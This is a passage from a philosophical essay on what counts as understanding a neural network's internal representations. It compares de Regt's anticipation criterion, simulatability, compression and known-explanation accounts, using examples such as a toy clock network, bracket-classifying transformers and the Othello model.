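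Philosophers had long disagreed about whether explanations provide understanding by tracing causes or by unifying phenomena. De Regt and Dieks present their criterion as reconciling the two views, because either kind of explanation can help people see what to expect. The manipulation account, by contrast, defines understanding as the ability to answer causal what-if questions.

### From a theory to a description of a network

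Nobody has a theory of the Golden Gate Bridge feature like the theory physicists have of gases. Applying the criterion to a representation inside a network therefore requires treating a person's description of it as the theory. The representation is then intelligible to her, under that description, if she can tell from the description what characteristic behaviour to expect.

Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, apply de Regt's criterion to machine-learning models in biology, and suggest that visualising data can make such a model more intelligible. They focus on how a model helps biologists understand proteins or cells, and expressly set aside how people can understand its inner workings. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asks how people can understand the models themselves.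 He argues that the aids they use need not be entirely faithful to the model, and that the audience matters. A doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model is not expected to become a computer scientist, so her understanding of the same aid will differ from an expert's. This dependence on the audience is close to what de Regt means by context.

Replacing the theory with a description assumes that the description has consequences. "It adds the angles and picks the hour on which both dials agree" has many, but the label "Golden Gate Bridge" implies little except that the feature will be active when a text mentions the bridge, so even a very skilled person could not foresee much from it.

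A second assumption is that the description is true of the network, at least on the points at issue. The criterion is about the consequences of T. Somebody who believes that Llama-3.1-8B adds months on a circle can see what her belief implies, even though some of those implications are false of Llama. De Regt deals with this by adding that scientists understand a phenomenon only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. For a network, the natural counterpart of these conditions is that the person's forecasts come true.

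Lawler notes that de Regt is concerned with scientific communities, so applying the criterion to a single person also changes it. Physicists of a given period share training, so it makes sense to ask what they could foresee. People who read descriptions of features may have much less in common, and what is obvious to one may not be obvious to another.

### Reading the two dials

We can picture the clock network's two circles as dials with twelve evenly spaced marks. The 30-degree dial is an ordinary clock face. On the 150-degree dial, consecutive hours are five marks apart, which puts them almost opposite each other. Hours that differ by five, such as 2 and 7, are side by side.

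With only this picture, a person can predict what will happen if the network loses the 150-degree dial. On the remaining dial, the right hour is close to the hours on either side of it, so their scores will differ only slightly. Noise in the scores will therefore cause more errors than before, mostly on those neighbouring hours. If the network loses the ordinary dial instead, most errors will fall on hours five away from the right one, which are next to it on the 150-degree dial. She can make both predictions without calculating any cosines, and the calculated scores agree with them.

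Other forecasts take more care. If both dials are intact, the hours two off come closest to beating the right one, because they are only two marks from it on each dial. Someone used to clocks will probably choose the neighbouring hours instead, but these are one mark away on the ordinary dial and five on the other. Adding up the marks on both dials puts all the wrong hours in the correct order, with totals of 4 for hours two off, 6 for hours one, three or five off, 8 for hours four off and 12 for the hour opposite.

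Suppose somebody gradually increases the weight of the 150-degree dial. The person can foresee that at a high enough weight, the network will behave almost as if the ordinary dial were not there, so at some point the closest wrong hours must change from those two off to those five off. But she can't tell when this will happen by looking at the dials, and needs the formula to find that it happens at a weight of about 3.7.

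### Forecasting how a network treats unfamiliar inputs

We invented the clock network, so we know its description is true. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make qualitative forecasts about trained networks. They used each network's internal activity on familiar inputs to predict which of two rules it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

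Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. A network could do this by counting, and label a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Or it could also check the nesting, and label a string true only if the counts match and the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or neither, like ((() , so both methods gave perfect results in training. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings like ))((, which a network that counts should label true and one that checks nesting should label false.

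All the networks learned the training task almost perfectly, but they classified the new strings differently. Some counted brackets and others tended towards the nesting rule, although only 28 of the 270 followed it on at least 90% of the new strings. Another 18 used only the first bracket to classify a new string. They cannot have done this on the familiar strings, because they would have got many of them wrong.

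The forecast was based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier position a weight. In some networks, Li and colleagues found a head whose weights at the end of a string separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. They required the pattern to appear on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. A network that only counts has no obvious use for such a head, so one would guess that a network with one checks nesting.

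The guess was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. That figure is somewhat less impressive given that only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting. The method also missed about a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule, so the absence of such a head is weak evidence of counting.

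Li and colleagues also compared the heads with a much simpler predictor, each network's training settings. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so 0.5 is chance. On networks held out at random, the heads scored 0.85 and the settings 0.95. But when they held out all the networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the heads scored 0.73 and the settings 0.54. The heads are therefore most useful for networks unlike those already tested.

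A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front begins with "Doesn't". In training, the first auxiliary was always the right one to move. Networks with a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to move the right one in new sentences. On held-out networks, this head scored 0.76.

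These forecasts are the right kind for the anticipation account because they concern which rule a network will follow, not its exact outputs. But the study did not test whether people told about the heads could make the forecasts themselves. And in the bracket task, a standard statistical classifier did slightly better than the heads, at 0.88, using 15 summary numbers about attention that ignored nesting. A successful forecast therefore does not show that the forecaster has an intelligible description. The heads do have an advantage, since a person can use them to guess which rule to expect before seeing any results, whereas the classifier first had to be trained on networks whose behaviour the researchers already knew.

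### Foresight from a correlation

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks' behaviour depended on the heads. They made the heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier positions. In the question task, this left the networks' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged, so the heads predicted the rule without contributing to it in any way the researchers could detect.

In the bracket task, some heads always favoured the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and flattening attention in networks with these heads made the networks follow the nesting rule less. Other heads favoured different places depending on how the string ended. More surprisingly, flattening attention in networks with these heads made the networks follow the rule more, as if the heads had been interfering with it. But the researchers found this reversal when they sorted heads by what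 they did on new strings. When they sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, flattening attention tended to make networks with either type follow the rule less. The question task is therefore the clearer example of a head that predicts behaviour without producing it.

Lawler points out that de Regt's criterion commits him to the view that citing a correlation can provide understanding, which she considers controversial. The question task is a good test of this view. Someone who knows about the head can often predict how a network will treat new sentences, but would be wrong to think the head is responsible. Li and colleagues accept this and describe their aim as instrumentalist, meaning that they treat a structure as part of a useful scientific model of the network without insisting that it is the true mechanism.

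On the anticipation account, this person seems to understand something about the network. It is less clear that she understands the head, because she predicts how the whole network will behave, and she might have predicted it just as well from some other sign. It seems reasonable to count the representation itself as intelligible to her only if her predictions are about what the representation does.

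Li and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with small networks and artificial tasks, where they knew the candidate rules beforehand and could train hundreds of networks for comparison. A researcher who wants to predict how one large language model will behave has neither advantage.

### Where calculation begins

One objection to the criterion is that the line between calculating and not calculating is vague. In the gas example, a person may notice that if the molecules move twice as fast, each hits the wall twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure must be four times as high. Both this reasoning and adding up the marks on the two dials involve some arithmetic. If that counts as calculation, few people could anticipate much without calculating, but if it doesn't, it is hard to say why a quick sum of cosines should.

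The criterion excludes only exact calculation, so it allows rough estimates, which helps a little. De Regt could also say that the line between anticipating and calculating depends on the context. A practised physicist may see at once that the pressure is four times as high, while a beginner has to work it out. An anticipation test can set the line by rule, for instance by banning pencils and allowing ten seconds per question.

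Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which Lawrence and colleagues discuss, offers a more principled way to draw the line. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can know its outcome without simulating it. Other processes have shortcuts. On this view, a person can do a little arithmetic as long as they skip most of what the network does. Comparing distances on two dials qualifies because it avoids scoring all twelve hours, while working through the twelve scores by hand doesn't, however fast the person is. The idea also limits the anticipation account, since if part of a network is irreducible, nobody could foresee what it does, however good the description.

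Someone who has memorised the answers also doesn't calculate. The person from the last section who learned a table of 1,728 swaps could instantly recite where each one leads. But she doesn't get the answers from a description of the circles, so she doesn't recognise them as consequences of anything.

### Forecasts that come easily and are wrong

A quick, confident forecast may be mistaken, as when someone expects the intact clock network's closest wrong answers to be the neighbouring hours. *Understanding Physics* (2021) cites J. D. Trout's argument that scientists have often felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong. Such feelings do not meet the criterion, because nobody can recognise a consequence that does not follow.

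A false description is harder to deal with, because its consequences may still follow logically. De Regt's requirement that explanations fit the observations rules out some false descriptions, but Khalifa doubts that it is enough. A just-so story, made up to suit existing observations, can be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with those observations, yet still seem to provide no understanding. He adds that de Regt treats fit with observations as a value that scientists may weigh differently from case to case, which makes the requirement easier to satisfy. Interpretability is especially open to this problem because researchers often describe a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it.

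The best remedy is to ask for forecasts in cases where rival descriptions disagree. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might use professions as a proxy for gender or might use gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both readings, so they can decide between them only by testing their different predictions about inputs unlike the training data. One could likewise decide between the month circle and the base-ten sum in Llama by asking which questions the model is likely to get wrong under each description.

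### One criterion among several

De Regt presents his criterion as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. Scientists who can foresee a theory's consequences find it intelligible, but those who can't may find it intelligible in some other way. Khalifa observes that de Regt offers no other criteria, although the name de Regt gives this one, CIT<sub>1</sub>, suggests that there could be more. Lawler concludes that de Regt cannot use the criterion to test whether a theory is intelligible, as he sometimes seems to, because a theory that fails the test might still be intelligible.

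The anticipation account is therefore stronger than de Regt's if it makes foresight necessary. In his much wider general definition, intelligibility is the value that scientists attribute to whichever qualities of a theory make it easier to use. A mathematician who has no intuition for the two dials but reasons fluently with the formula might find the clock network intelligible in this sense.

Lawler also thinks that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that the theory is intelligible, not what makes it so. A reliable sign is enough for a test of understanding, though not for a definition. Mario Krenn and colleagues have built on the criterion in a test involving a teacher, a student and a referee. Still, if a person passes an anticipation test, we have good reason to say that she understands, whereas if she fails, we may need to try another kind of test.

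### Getting a feel for a model by running it

Foresight can also come from experience. In 1990, the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues reported on a simulation of a nickel tip brought close to a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped to the tip, and when the researchers withdrew it after contact, a thin gold wire formed. Lenhard reports that Landman was amazed, because gold is not supposed to do this. Some years later, researchers confirmed the effect with an atomic force microscope. The simulation was based on well-known laws, but the equations are too complicated for anyone to predict the wire from them. A review of Lenhard's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the theory behind a simulation is often far from enough for even a qualitative prediction. A researcher with all of a network's weights is in much the same position as a physicist with only the laws.

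Lenhard argues that people can still gain a practical grasp of such a model, which he calls pragmatic understanding, by running it many times and varying the settings. In another of Landman's simulations, a lubricant between two sliding surfaces formed ordered layers when the gap was extremely narrow, which increased the friction. When Landman and his colleagues made the gap oscillate, the layers became less ordered and the friction fell. An engineer could use this as a design rule even though the model remained opaque. Lenhard does not dispute that explanations based on theory are superior, but thinks they may be out of reach in many areas of nanoscience. He differs from Feynman in holding that a feeling for the consequences can come from experience of what the model does, rather than from insight into the equations.

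Somebody could get to know the clock network by switching off one part after another and watching where the errors fall. After a week she could foresee the network's behaviour without calculation, even though she had never heard of the dials. Defenders of the anticipation account can reply that their criterion concerns what a person recognises from a description, and that she has no description of the representation. But this reply is in tension with de Regt's emphasis on skill, because she is clearly skilled.

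Her week of practice may also have given her a rough description of her own, such as that one part of the network separates neighbouring hours and another separates distant ones. If this lets her predict the effects of changes she has not tried, there is little reason to deny that she has begun to understand the representation. But if she can predict only repetitions of what she has already watched, she understands it no better than the person who memorised the table.

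## Other standards: full simulation, short description, familiar concepts, known explanation

A person who has spent a week experimenting with the clock network may be able to predict much of what it does without being able to work through its steps. She would fail a standard proposed by Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, which requires her to work through them. Other researchers and philosophers consider instead how short a person's description is, whether it uses concepts she already has, or whether she knows the correct explanation.

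### Stepping through the whole model

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats transparency as the opposite of opacity. It uses "simulatability" only for transparency of the entire model, as distinct from transparency of its individual components or training algorithm. The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* restates Lipton's definition as a requirement that a person be able to step through the model's procedure on a given input and reach the same decision in a reasonable amount of time. This is stricter than requiring the person only to predict the output.

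The clock network meets this standard because a person with a table of cosines can work through a sum like 9 plus 5 in a few minutes. The standard is attractive because it leaves nothing out, whereas relying on an autoencoder's features may leave something out.

Researchers have no standard test for simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) cites an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the real output. The 2020 paper instead used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It also asked how a formula behaves when one of its variables changes, but counted this as a measure of whether a person can interpret the formula part by part, rather than of simulatability. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) likewise gave 1,000 participants separate tasks for running a model and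 for answering what-if questions about small changes to its input. Other researchers don't test people. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to ensure they are simulatable.

What counts as a reasonable time depends on the person, but this hardly matters for large models. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) repeats Lipton's point that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity disappears once models differ in size by a few orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each piece of a word. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 250 years to produce the first piece. According to an online summary of Lipton's paper, a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree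 or an unwieldy list of rules, so the standard doesn't favour one type of model.

A network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote for the video game Breakout is compact in this way. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how language models can choose a network's weights without training it. In Astra's network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, so a person could work out a single move in about 15 minutes. The first layer calculates where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there.

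*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that a person can step through a model only if it is no better than people at its task. A comment on the post replies that training could in theory discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, although deep learning does not work this way. The comment also discusses deep networks trained to resemble small decision trees. A person can simulate the tree, but it agrees with the network on only about 85 to 90% of test examples, so for the rest the simulation gives a different answer from the network's.

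But someone can simulate a model perfectly without understanding it. A person given the clock network only as columns of decimals could do all the arithmetic correctly and not notice a circle. Simulation is not necessary for understanding either, since people now understand a good deal about how Llama adds months, and none of them could run Llama by hand. Lipton's standard is useful for a hospital that wants to check a small model's decisions on paper, but it does not suit a single representation inside a large network, because it requires too much arithmetic and not enough insight.

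### Understanding as compression

The person who memorised 1,728 swaps in the clock network has a long table, whereas someone who understands the two circles needs only a few sentences. Wilkenfeld had earlier defined understanding as having a representation one can manipulate, but came to think that this difference is what matters. *Understanding as Compression* (2019) holds that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. She has a kernel in her head and a way of working out the rest.

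Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic so that he could write it down quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers a few essential points and reconstructs the proof from them. Wilkenfeld thinks his new account handles such cases better than his old one, which looked for abilities such as correcting small mistakes in a proof. The student might correct his mistakes by reciting large stretches from memory, which would not show that he understood the proof.

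Information theory offers a way to measure compression. If *D* is some data and *M* a model of it, then *M* compresses *D* if

L(*M*) + L(*D*|*M*) < L(*D*),

where L is the length of a description in bits. L(*M*) is the length of the model, and L(*D*|*M*) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data from it. In the clock network, each entry in the table of swaps is one of twelve hours, which takes about 3.6 bits, so the whole table takes about 6,200 bits if we ignore ties. A rule for placing the hours, adding the angles and scoring the answers fits into 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at eight bits per character. Nothing needs adding, because the rule yields every entry. It also covers swaps on the other circle and changes in weight, which the table does not.

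Short descriptions are also less prone to fitting random errors in the data. An elaborate curve can pass close to every point in a set of measurements and still predict new measurements badly, because it has fitted the errors as well as the real pattern. Wilkenfeld admits that his account might favour the elaborate curve for someone who cared only about the original points. So we should judge a description of a network by how well it compresses behaviour that the person has not yet seen.

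Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use these ideas to choose between explanations of networks. They were responding to a real problem, since two teams had given mutually inconsistent explanations of what appeared to be the same model, and both looked valid. One thing they look for is that an explanation be "hard to vary". They call an explanation *E* hard to vary if no small edit improves

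log P(data|*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where the first term measures how well *E* fits the data and *k* measures its complexity. Adding a special exception to an explanation so that it fits one more awkward result increases both terms, and is worthwhile only if the fit improves by more than the complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity.

But one can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of entities in it, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that these measures may rank explanations differently, and that it isn't always clear what counts as an entity. For instance, one could describe the positions in the clock network as twelve points on the surface of a doughnut, with one circle running around the hole and the other passing through it. Although the doughnut is a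 single object, most people would find the two dials much easier to use.

### Whether the shortest code is the most usable

Probably the best-known example of an unusable short code comes from logic. The Sheffer stroke, written ↑, can replace the separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". *A* ↑ *B* means "not both *A* and *B*". Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom written with this symbol is enough for the logic of these connectives. Hardly anybody finds this notation easier to reason with. For example, "*A* or *B*" becomes (*A* ↑ *A*) ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*).

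Wilkenfeld replies that his account concerns understanding in people, so only compression that a person can use counts. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue instead that the stroke shortens the model but lengthens L(*D*|*M*), because ordinary statements take many more symbols to write. They say this added length outweighs the benefit of a shorter model in everyday reasoning, but they think the discovery was a real advance for someone studying the structure of logic itself.

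Their answer explains why the stroke is clumsy for writing statements, but not why Nicod's axiom is hard to reason from. We could define "or" and the other familiar symbols once, adding little length, and then write statements as briefly as before, but deriving anything from the axiom would still be very difficult. The length of a description doesn't measure the work of unpacking it. Wilkenfeld's restriction to usable compression helps with this problem, and it also means that counting bits isn't enough to measure how well someone understands.

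Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model lets a person predict things, and she does not need to separately store what she can predict, so on their view compression is a consequence of understanding and not the same thing. The astronomer Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also compress Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would exploit patterns in the notation and would not help anyone predict where Venus will be.

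A shorter description of a model may not make it easier to understand. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a finding that researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. This greatly shortens the list of weights, but a person who has the shorter list may know no more about what the network represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly points out that zip files don't obviously give anyone more understanding than the files they compress.

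Queloz and Beckmann also think human understanding is compact partly because memory is limited, but more for social reasons. An expert has to show others quickly that they can trust her, and a teacher has to pass on what she knows through conversation, which can convey only so much. Both demands favour a few general principles. Training a neural network only to predict accurately imposes neither demand, so the network may end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. If they are right, there is no reason to expect that people can use a network's way of compressing its data.

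### A hundred lines of code

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that less than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students readily learn how this code works. After training, researchers have every weight and operation, which is in one sense a complete description, but there may be no compact account of how the trained network recognises objects. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we best understand neural networks through how they develop and learn.

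The training code alone is not the short description that compression accounts require, because reproducing the weights also takes the training data and the random choices made during training. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* asks whether any description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. With the code, the data and the random choices, a computer could in principle recreate the network exactly, but a person could not use them to work out a single feature without training the network again. This may be the clearest case of a description that is much shorter to state than to unpack.

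A reader can also learn little from the code about which representation a network will acquire. The 270 bracket networks from the last section learned the same task with similar code but did not all follow the same rule on new strings. Someone who understood every line of the training program would still have to look inside a network, or test it, to find out which rule it followed.

Lillicrap and Kording hope that researchers may one day have an intermediate language for writing powerful networks without training them. Astra's Breakout network is a small step in this direction. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* notes that each element of the network has a clear explanation, because the language model decides what each unit should compute before it sets the weights. So far, however, every model tested has scored higher with ordinary programs than with networks it wrote.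 Nobody knows whether a network that can hold a conversation has a description a person could use, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that the brain may not have one.

### Concepts people already have

A description can also be easy to use because it relies on what people already know. "Golden Gate Bridge" is short, but it helps mainly because people know what the bridge looks like and where it is. On the familiar-concepts view, a representation is intelligible if it matches a concept people already have. A natural test is whether a person applying the concept picks out the same inputs as the representation does.

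The Othello network shows how easily a researcher can try the wrong concept. It learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being shown the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for the board in its activations in terms of black and white tiles. Linear probes, which look for a concept along a direction in activation space, recovered the board poorly, and the researchers needed more complicated probes to recover it well. One could have concluded that the network stored the board in a form people would find hard to grasp.

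In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then tried a different pair of concepts, classifying each tile as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes could easily decode this distinction.

The reason is that players take turns and the network predicts moves for both. Suppose one direction is positive when the tile on e4 is "mine" and negative when it is "yours". If the tile is black, the value is positive when Black is about to move and negative a move later, even though the tile has not changed. Over many positions, the direction is therefore almost useless to a linear probe for detecting whether the tile is black. A more complicated probe can succeed by also using whose turn it is.

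The difference matters for predicting what the network would do if its representation were changed. When Black is about to move, the network represents a black tile on e4 as "mine". If we copy that value into a position where White is about to move, someone who thinks in terms of black and white would expect the network to treat the tile as black, while someone who knows about "mine" and "yours" would expect it to treat the tile as white, because "mine" now means White's.

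Any Othello player knows both pairs of concepts, so this is a success for the familiar-concepts view, though it came late. Failing to find one familiar concept in a representation is therefore weak evidence that the representation is unintelligible. It is just as easy to wrongly conclude that a representation is intelligible, because a familiar concept may fit it in most cases but not all, as "coffee" did.

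### New words for what networks represent

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often solve problems with concepts that are not obvious to humans. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that we need new words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts. Existing words express human concepts, so they will often blur or distort a machine's concepts. They treat interpretability as a communication problem, and propose new words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

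As a proof of concept, they taught a language model one new word for controlling the length of its responses and another for making its responses more varied. The method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. People already had the concepts of length and variety, so the experiment supports the claim that people can give a model a new word for a human concept, but it doesn't show whether they can learn a concept from a model.

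A later paper by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), came closer to this second aim. The researchers trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. They tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect on the model's output. Sometimes the model gave what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the concept but that affect the model in a similar way. An engineer could use such a synonym to get the output she wants, but like the engineer who steers with a feature, she wouldn't know why it works.

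People may not always need a new word to understand a model's concept. "The tile belongs to the player about to move" describes the Othello network's concept in ordinary English. A single word would be handier, but people could learn it from that sentence. A new word is essential only when a concept has no definition in existing words that is short enough to use. People would have to learn such a concept from examples, if they could learn it at all. For instance, researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it.

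People can learn new concepts, so familiarity cannot be what makes a representation intelligible. Physicists had no concept of entropy until the nineteenth century, but they understand it now. Whether a person has acquired a concept depends on what she can do with it.

### Knowing the correct explanation

Khalifa thinks philosophers of understanding have appealed too quickly to special abilities. In *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012), he argued that older ideas about explanation could replace de Regt's account, and others like it, without loss. He sketched an alternative on which a person understands why something happens if she knows that it happens, that the facts which explain it are true, and how the correct explanatory link connects them. In the clock network, she might know that wrong answers two hours off score higher than those one hour off, that the network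 adds cosines from two circles, and that the 150-degree circle lowers the neighbours' scores.

This standard has the advantage of requiring a true explanation. Someone who believes in Llama's month circle may reason from it fluently, but she does not know the correct explanation, because no explanation of that kind is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to say what makes an explanation of a network correct. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For ordinary questions, the month circle is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

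Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, objects that a person can know an explanation without understanding it. (EMU is Khalifa's "explanatory model of understanding".) He imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that an aeroplane flies because the shape of its wing makes the air pressure higher below the wing than above it. She knows what the words mean, remembers the sentences and believes them because she trusts him. But if he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she can't answer.

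Newman compares his daughter with his philosophy students. The students have forgotten most of their physics, but they see that higher pressure below a wing pushes it up, and they recognise that a hang-glider works in the same way. Some can also calculate what happens if the wing's area doubles. Newman thinks that understanding an explanation does not require this calculation, and that de Regt therefore asks for too much. His daughter lacks the ability to follow the explanation. He regards that ability as knowing how to do something, not as knowing further facts.

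In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa replies to Newman that he never claimed ordinary logical reasoning was enough, and that he offered his three conditions only as a foil to de Regt's view. He thinks the students simply know more than the daughter. They know why hang-gliders fly as well as why aeroplanes do, and they may know in more detail how the pressure is linked to the lift. He also accepts that understanding involves abilities, as long as they are the reliable abilities by which people come to know correct explanations.

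This reply narrows the dispute a great deal. Khalifa can say that each new case a student handles is another explanation she knows, and Newman can say that she handles it because she has a skill. The difference matters little to someone testing whether a person understands the clock network. On either view, the tester should ask what would happen if the 150-degree circle were gone, because a person could repeat that the circle lowers the neighbours' scores without understanding the network.

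Another difficulty is that people may understand something without an explanation. *Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp, 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton). Galileo imagined tying a heavy object to a light one and letting them fall. If heavier objects fell faster, the light object should slow the heavy one down, yet the two together are heavier and should fall faster than either alone. The contradiction shows that speed of fall can't depend on mass in this way, but doesn't directly explain why. Peter Lipton thinks someone who follows the argument still gains understanding.

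In a similar case from interpretability, someone who knew only that Nanda and colleagues' addition network fails without its five speeds would know that it depends on the circles, but not how it uses them. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, can allow that this person understands something. He treats a good, correct explanation as the ideal and judges other kinds of understanding by how well they replicate what that explanation would provide. That seems right for the addition network, where knowing how the circles produce the answer is better than knowing only that they matter.

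### Which rivals reduce to the main accounts

Kelp sorts theories of understanding into those that require knowledge of explanations and those that require an ability to manipulate representations. He puts de Regt's view and Wilkenfeld's earlier one in the second group, which places the manipulation and anticipation accounts together and separates them from Khalifa's. In practice, testing for known explanation is similar to testing for the ability to manipulate representations, because a person who knows the correct explanatory links in enough detail can say what would happen if those links were different. If she can't, we have reason to doubt that she knows more than the wording of the explanation.

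Kelp argues that understanding does not require the ability to draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate representations. He imagines a being who knows everything but has none of these abilities, and he thinks it would still understand everything. But this being would already know the answer to every what-if question, while people have to work most answers out. The example therefore bears on what understanding is, but hardly at all on how to test people for it.

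Compression falls under one or the other of the two main accounts, depending on what a person needs from her short description. If she needs answers about interventions, she must have the ability that the manipulation account describes. Wilkenfeld himself says that someone with a compressed representation can often do just what de Regt requires, which is to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences. Queloz and Beckmann include predicting new cases, answering what-if questions and making errors that follow a pattern among their signs of understanding. Length, however, does not reduce to either ability. If two people gave the same answers, one from a paragraph and the other from a page of rules, compression accounts would say that the first understands better. This is a useful way to compare descriptions, provided that both people can unpack them.

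A familiar concept can help a person predict what a feature will do because it brings many expectations with it, but those expectations can mislead if they aren't true of the network. A person can have a familiar label for a feature and still be wrong about both its typical behaviour and the effects of changing it, so familiarity is not the same as being able to predict either.

Full simulation is the standard furthest from both accounts. Someone who can step through a model can also change a weight on paper and step through it again, so in time she could answer any what-if question. But she would be running the edited network by hand, as a laptop would run it, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would call that an experiment on the model rather than an inference about it. The anticipation account excludes her method outright because the method is entirely exact calculation.

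## Whether the two abilities come apart

Weld and Bansal claim that people who can simulate a model can also predict how a change would affect its output, but not always the reverse. In their example, a model classifies text by adding up word weights. A reader may know how leaving out "awful" would change the total, but she can't tell whether the model will call the text positive or negative unless she also adds up the other weights.

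A person who can answer what-if questions but can't predict outputs must know the effects of only some changes, or only the direction of those effects. If she knew the output for one text and exactly how any change to the text would affect it, she could work out the output for any other text by treating it as a changed version of the first.

Predicting an output also differs slightly from the ability the anticipation account requires. In a simulation test, the person usually has to give the model's exact answer and may calculate it, while in an anticipation test they have to say what kind of behaviour to expect without calculating. What-if tests and anticipation tests differ in whether the question is about a changed model and whether the person may calculate. Some questions test both abilities at once. For example, someone might have ten seconds to say which errors will become more common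 if the clock network loses its 150-degree circle.

### Adding a third circle

Suppose an engineer adds a third circle to the clock network, on which hour *n* lies at 120*n* degrees. This circle has three positions, each shared by four hours, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all lie in the same place. Each hour's score is now the sum of three cosines.

Someone who pictures the circles as dials can see that the right hour will win by more than before, because its closest rivals used to be the hours two off, and these are a third of a turn away from it on the new dial. She can also see that the hours three off will do better, because they share its position there. If she adds up the distances from the right hour on all three dials, the hours three off are now the closest rivals, at 6 marks against 8 for the hours two off. The calculated scores give the same closest rivals. But she can't see from the dials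 that the right hour's lead doubles, from 1 to 2.

Another case is 9 plus 5, with hour 9 moved to hour 10's position on the 150-degree circle only. The network answered 3 when it had two circles, so the memorised table of swaps gives 3, but with three circles it answers 5. On the dials, 2, 3 and 5 are each five marks away in total, so a person who pictures the dials can narrow the answer to those three but can't choose between them. Someone with the formula can calculate that 5 scores highest, at 1.5, compared with 1.37 for 3 and 1.13 for 2.

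| What the person has | The swap with two circles | The closest wrong hours with three circles, in ten seconds | The swap with three circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memorised table | 3 (right) | No answer | 3 (wrong) |
| The formula and a pencil | 3 (right) | Probably no answer in time | 5 (right) |
| The picture of the dials | 3 (right) | Three hours off (right) | 2, 3 or 5 |

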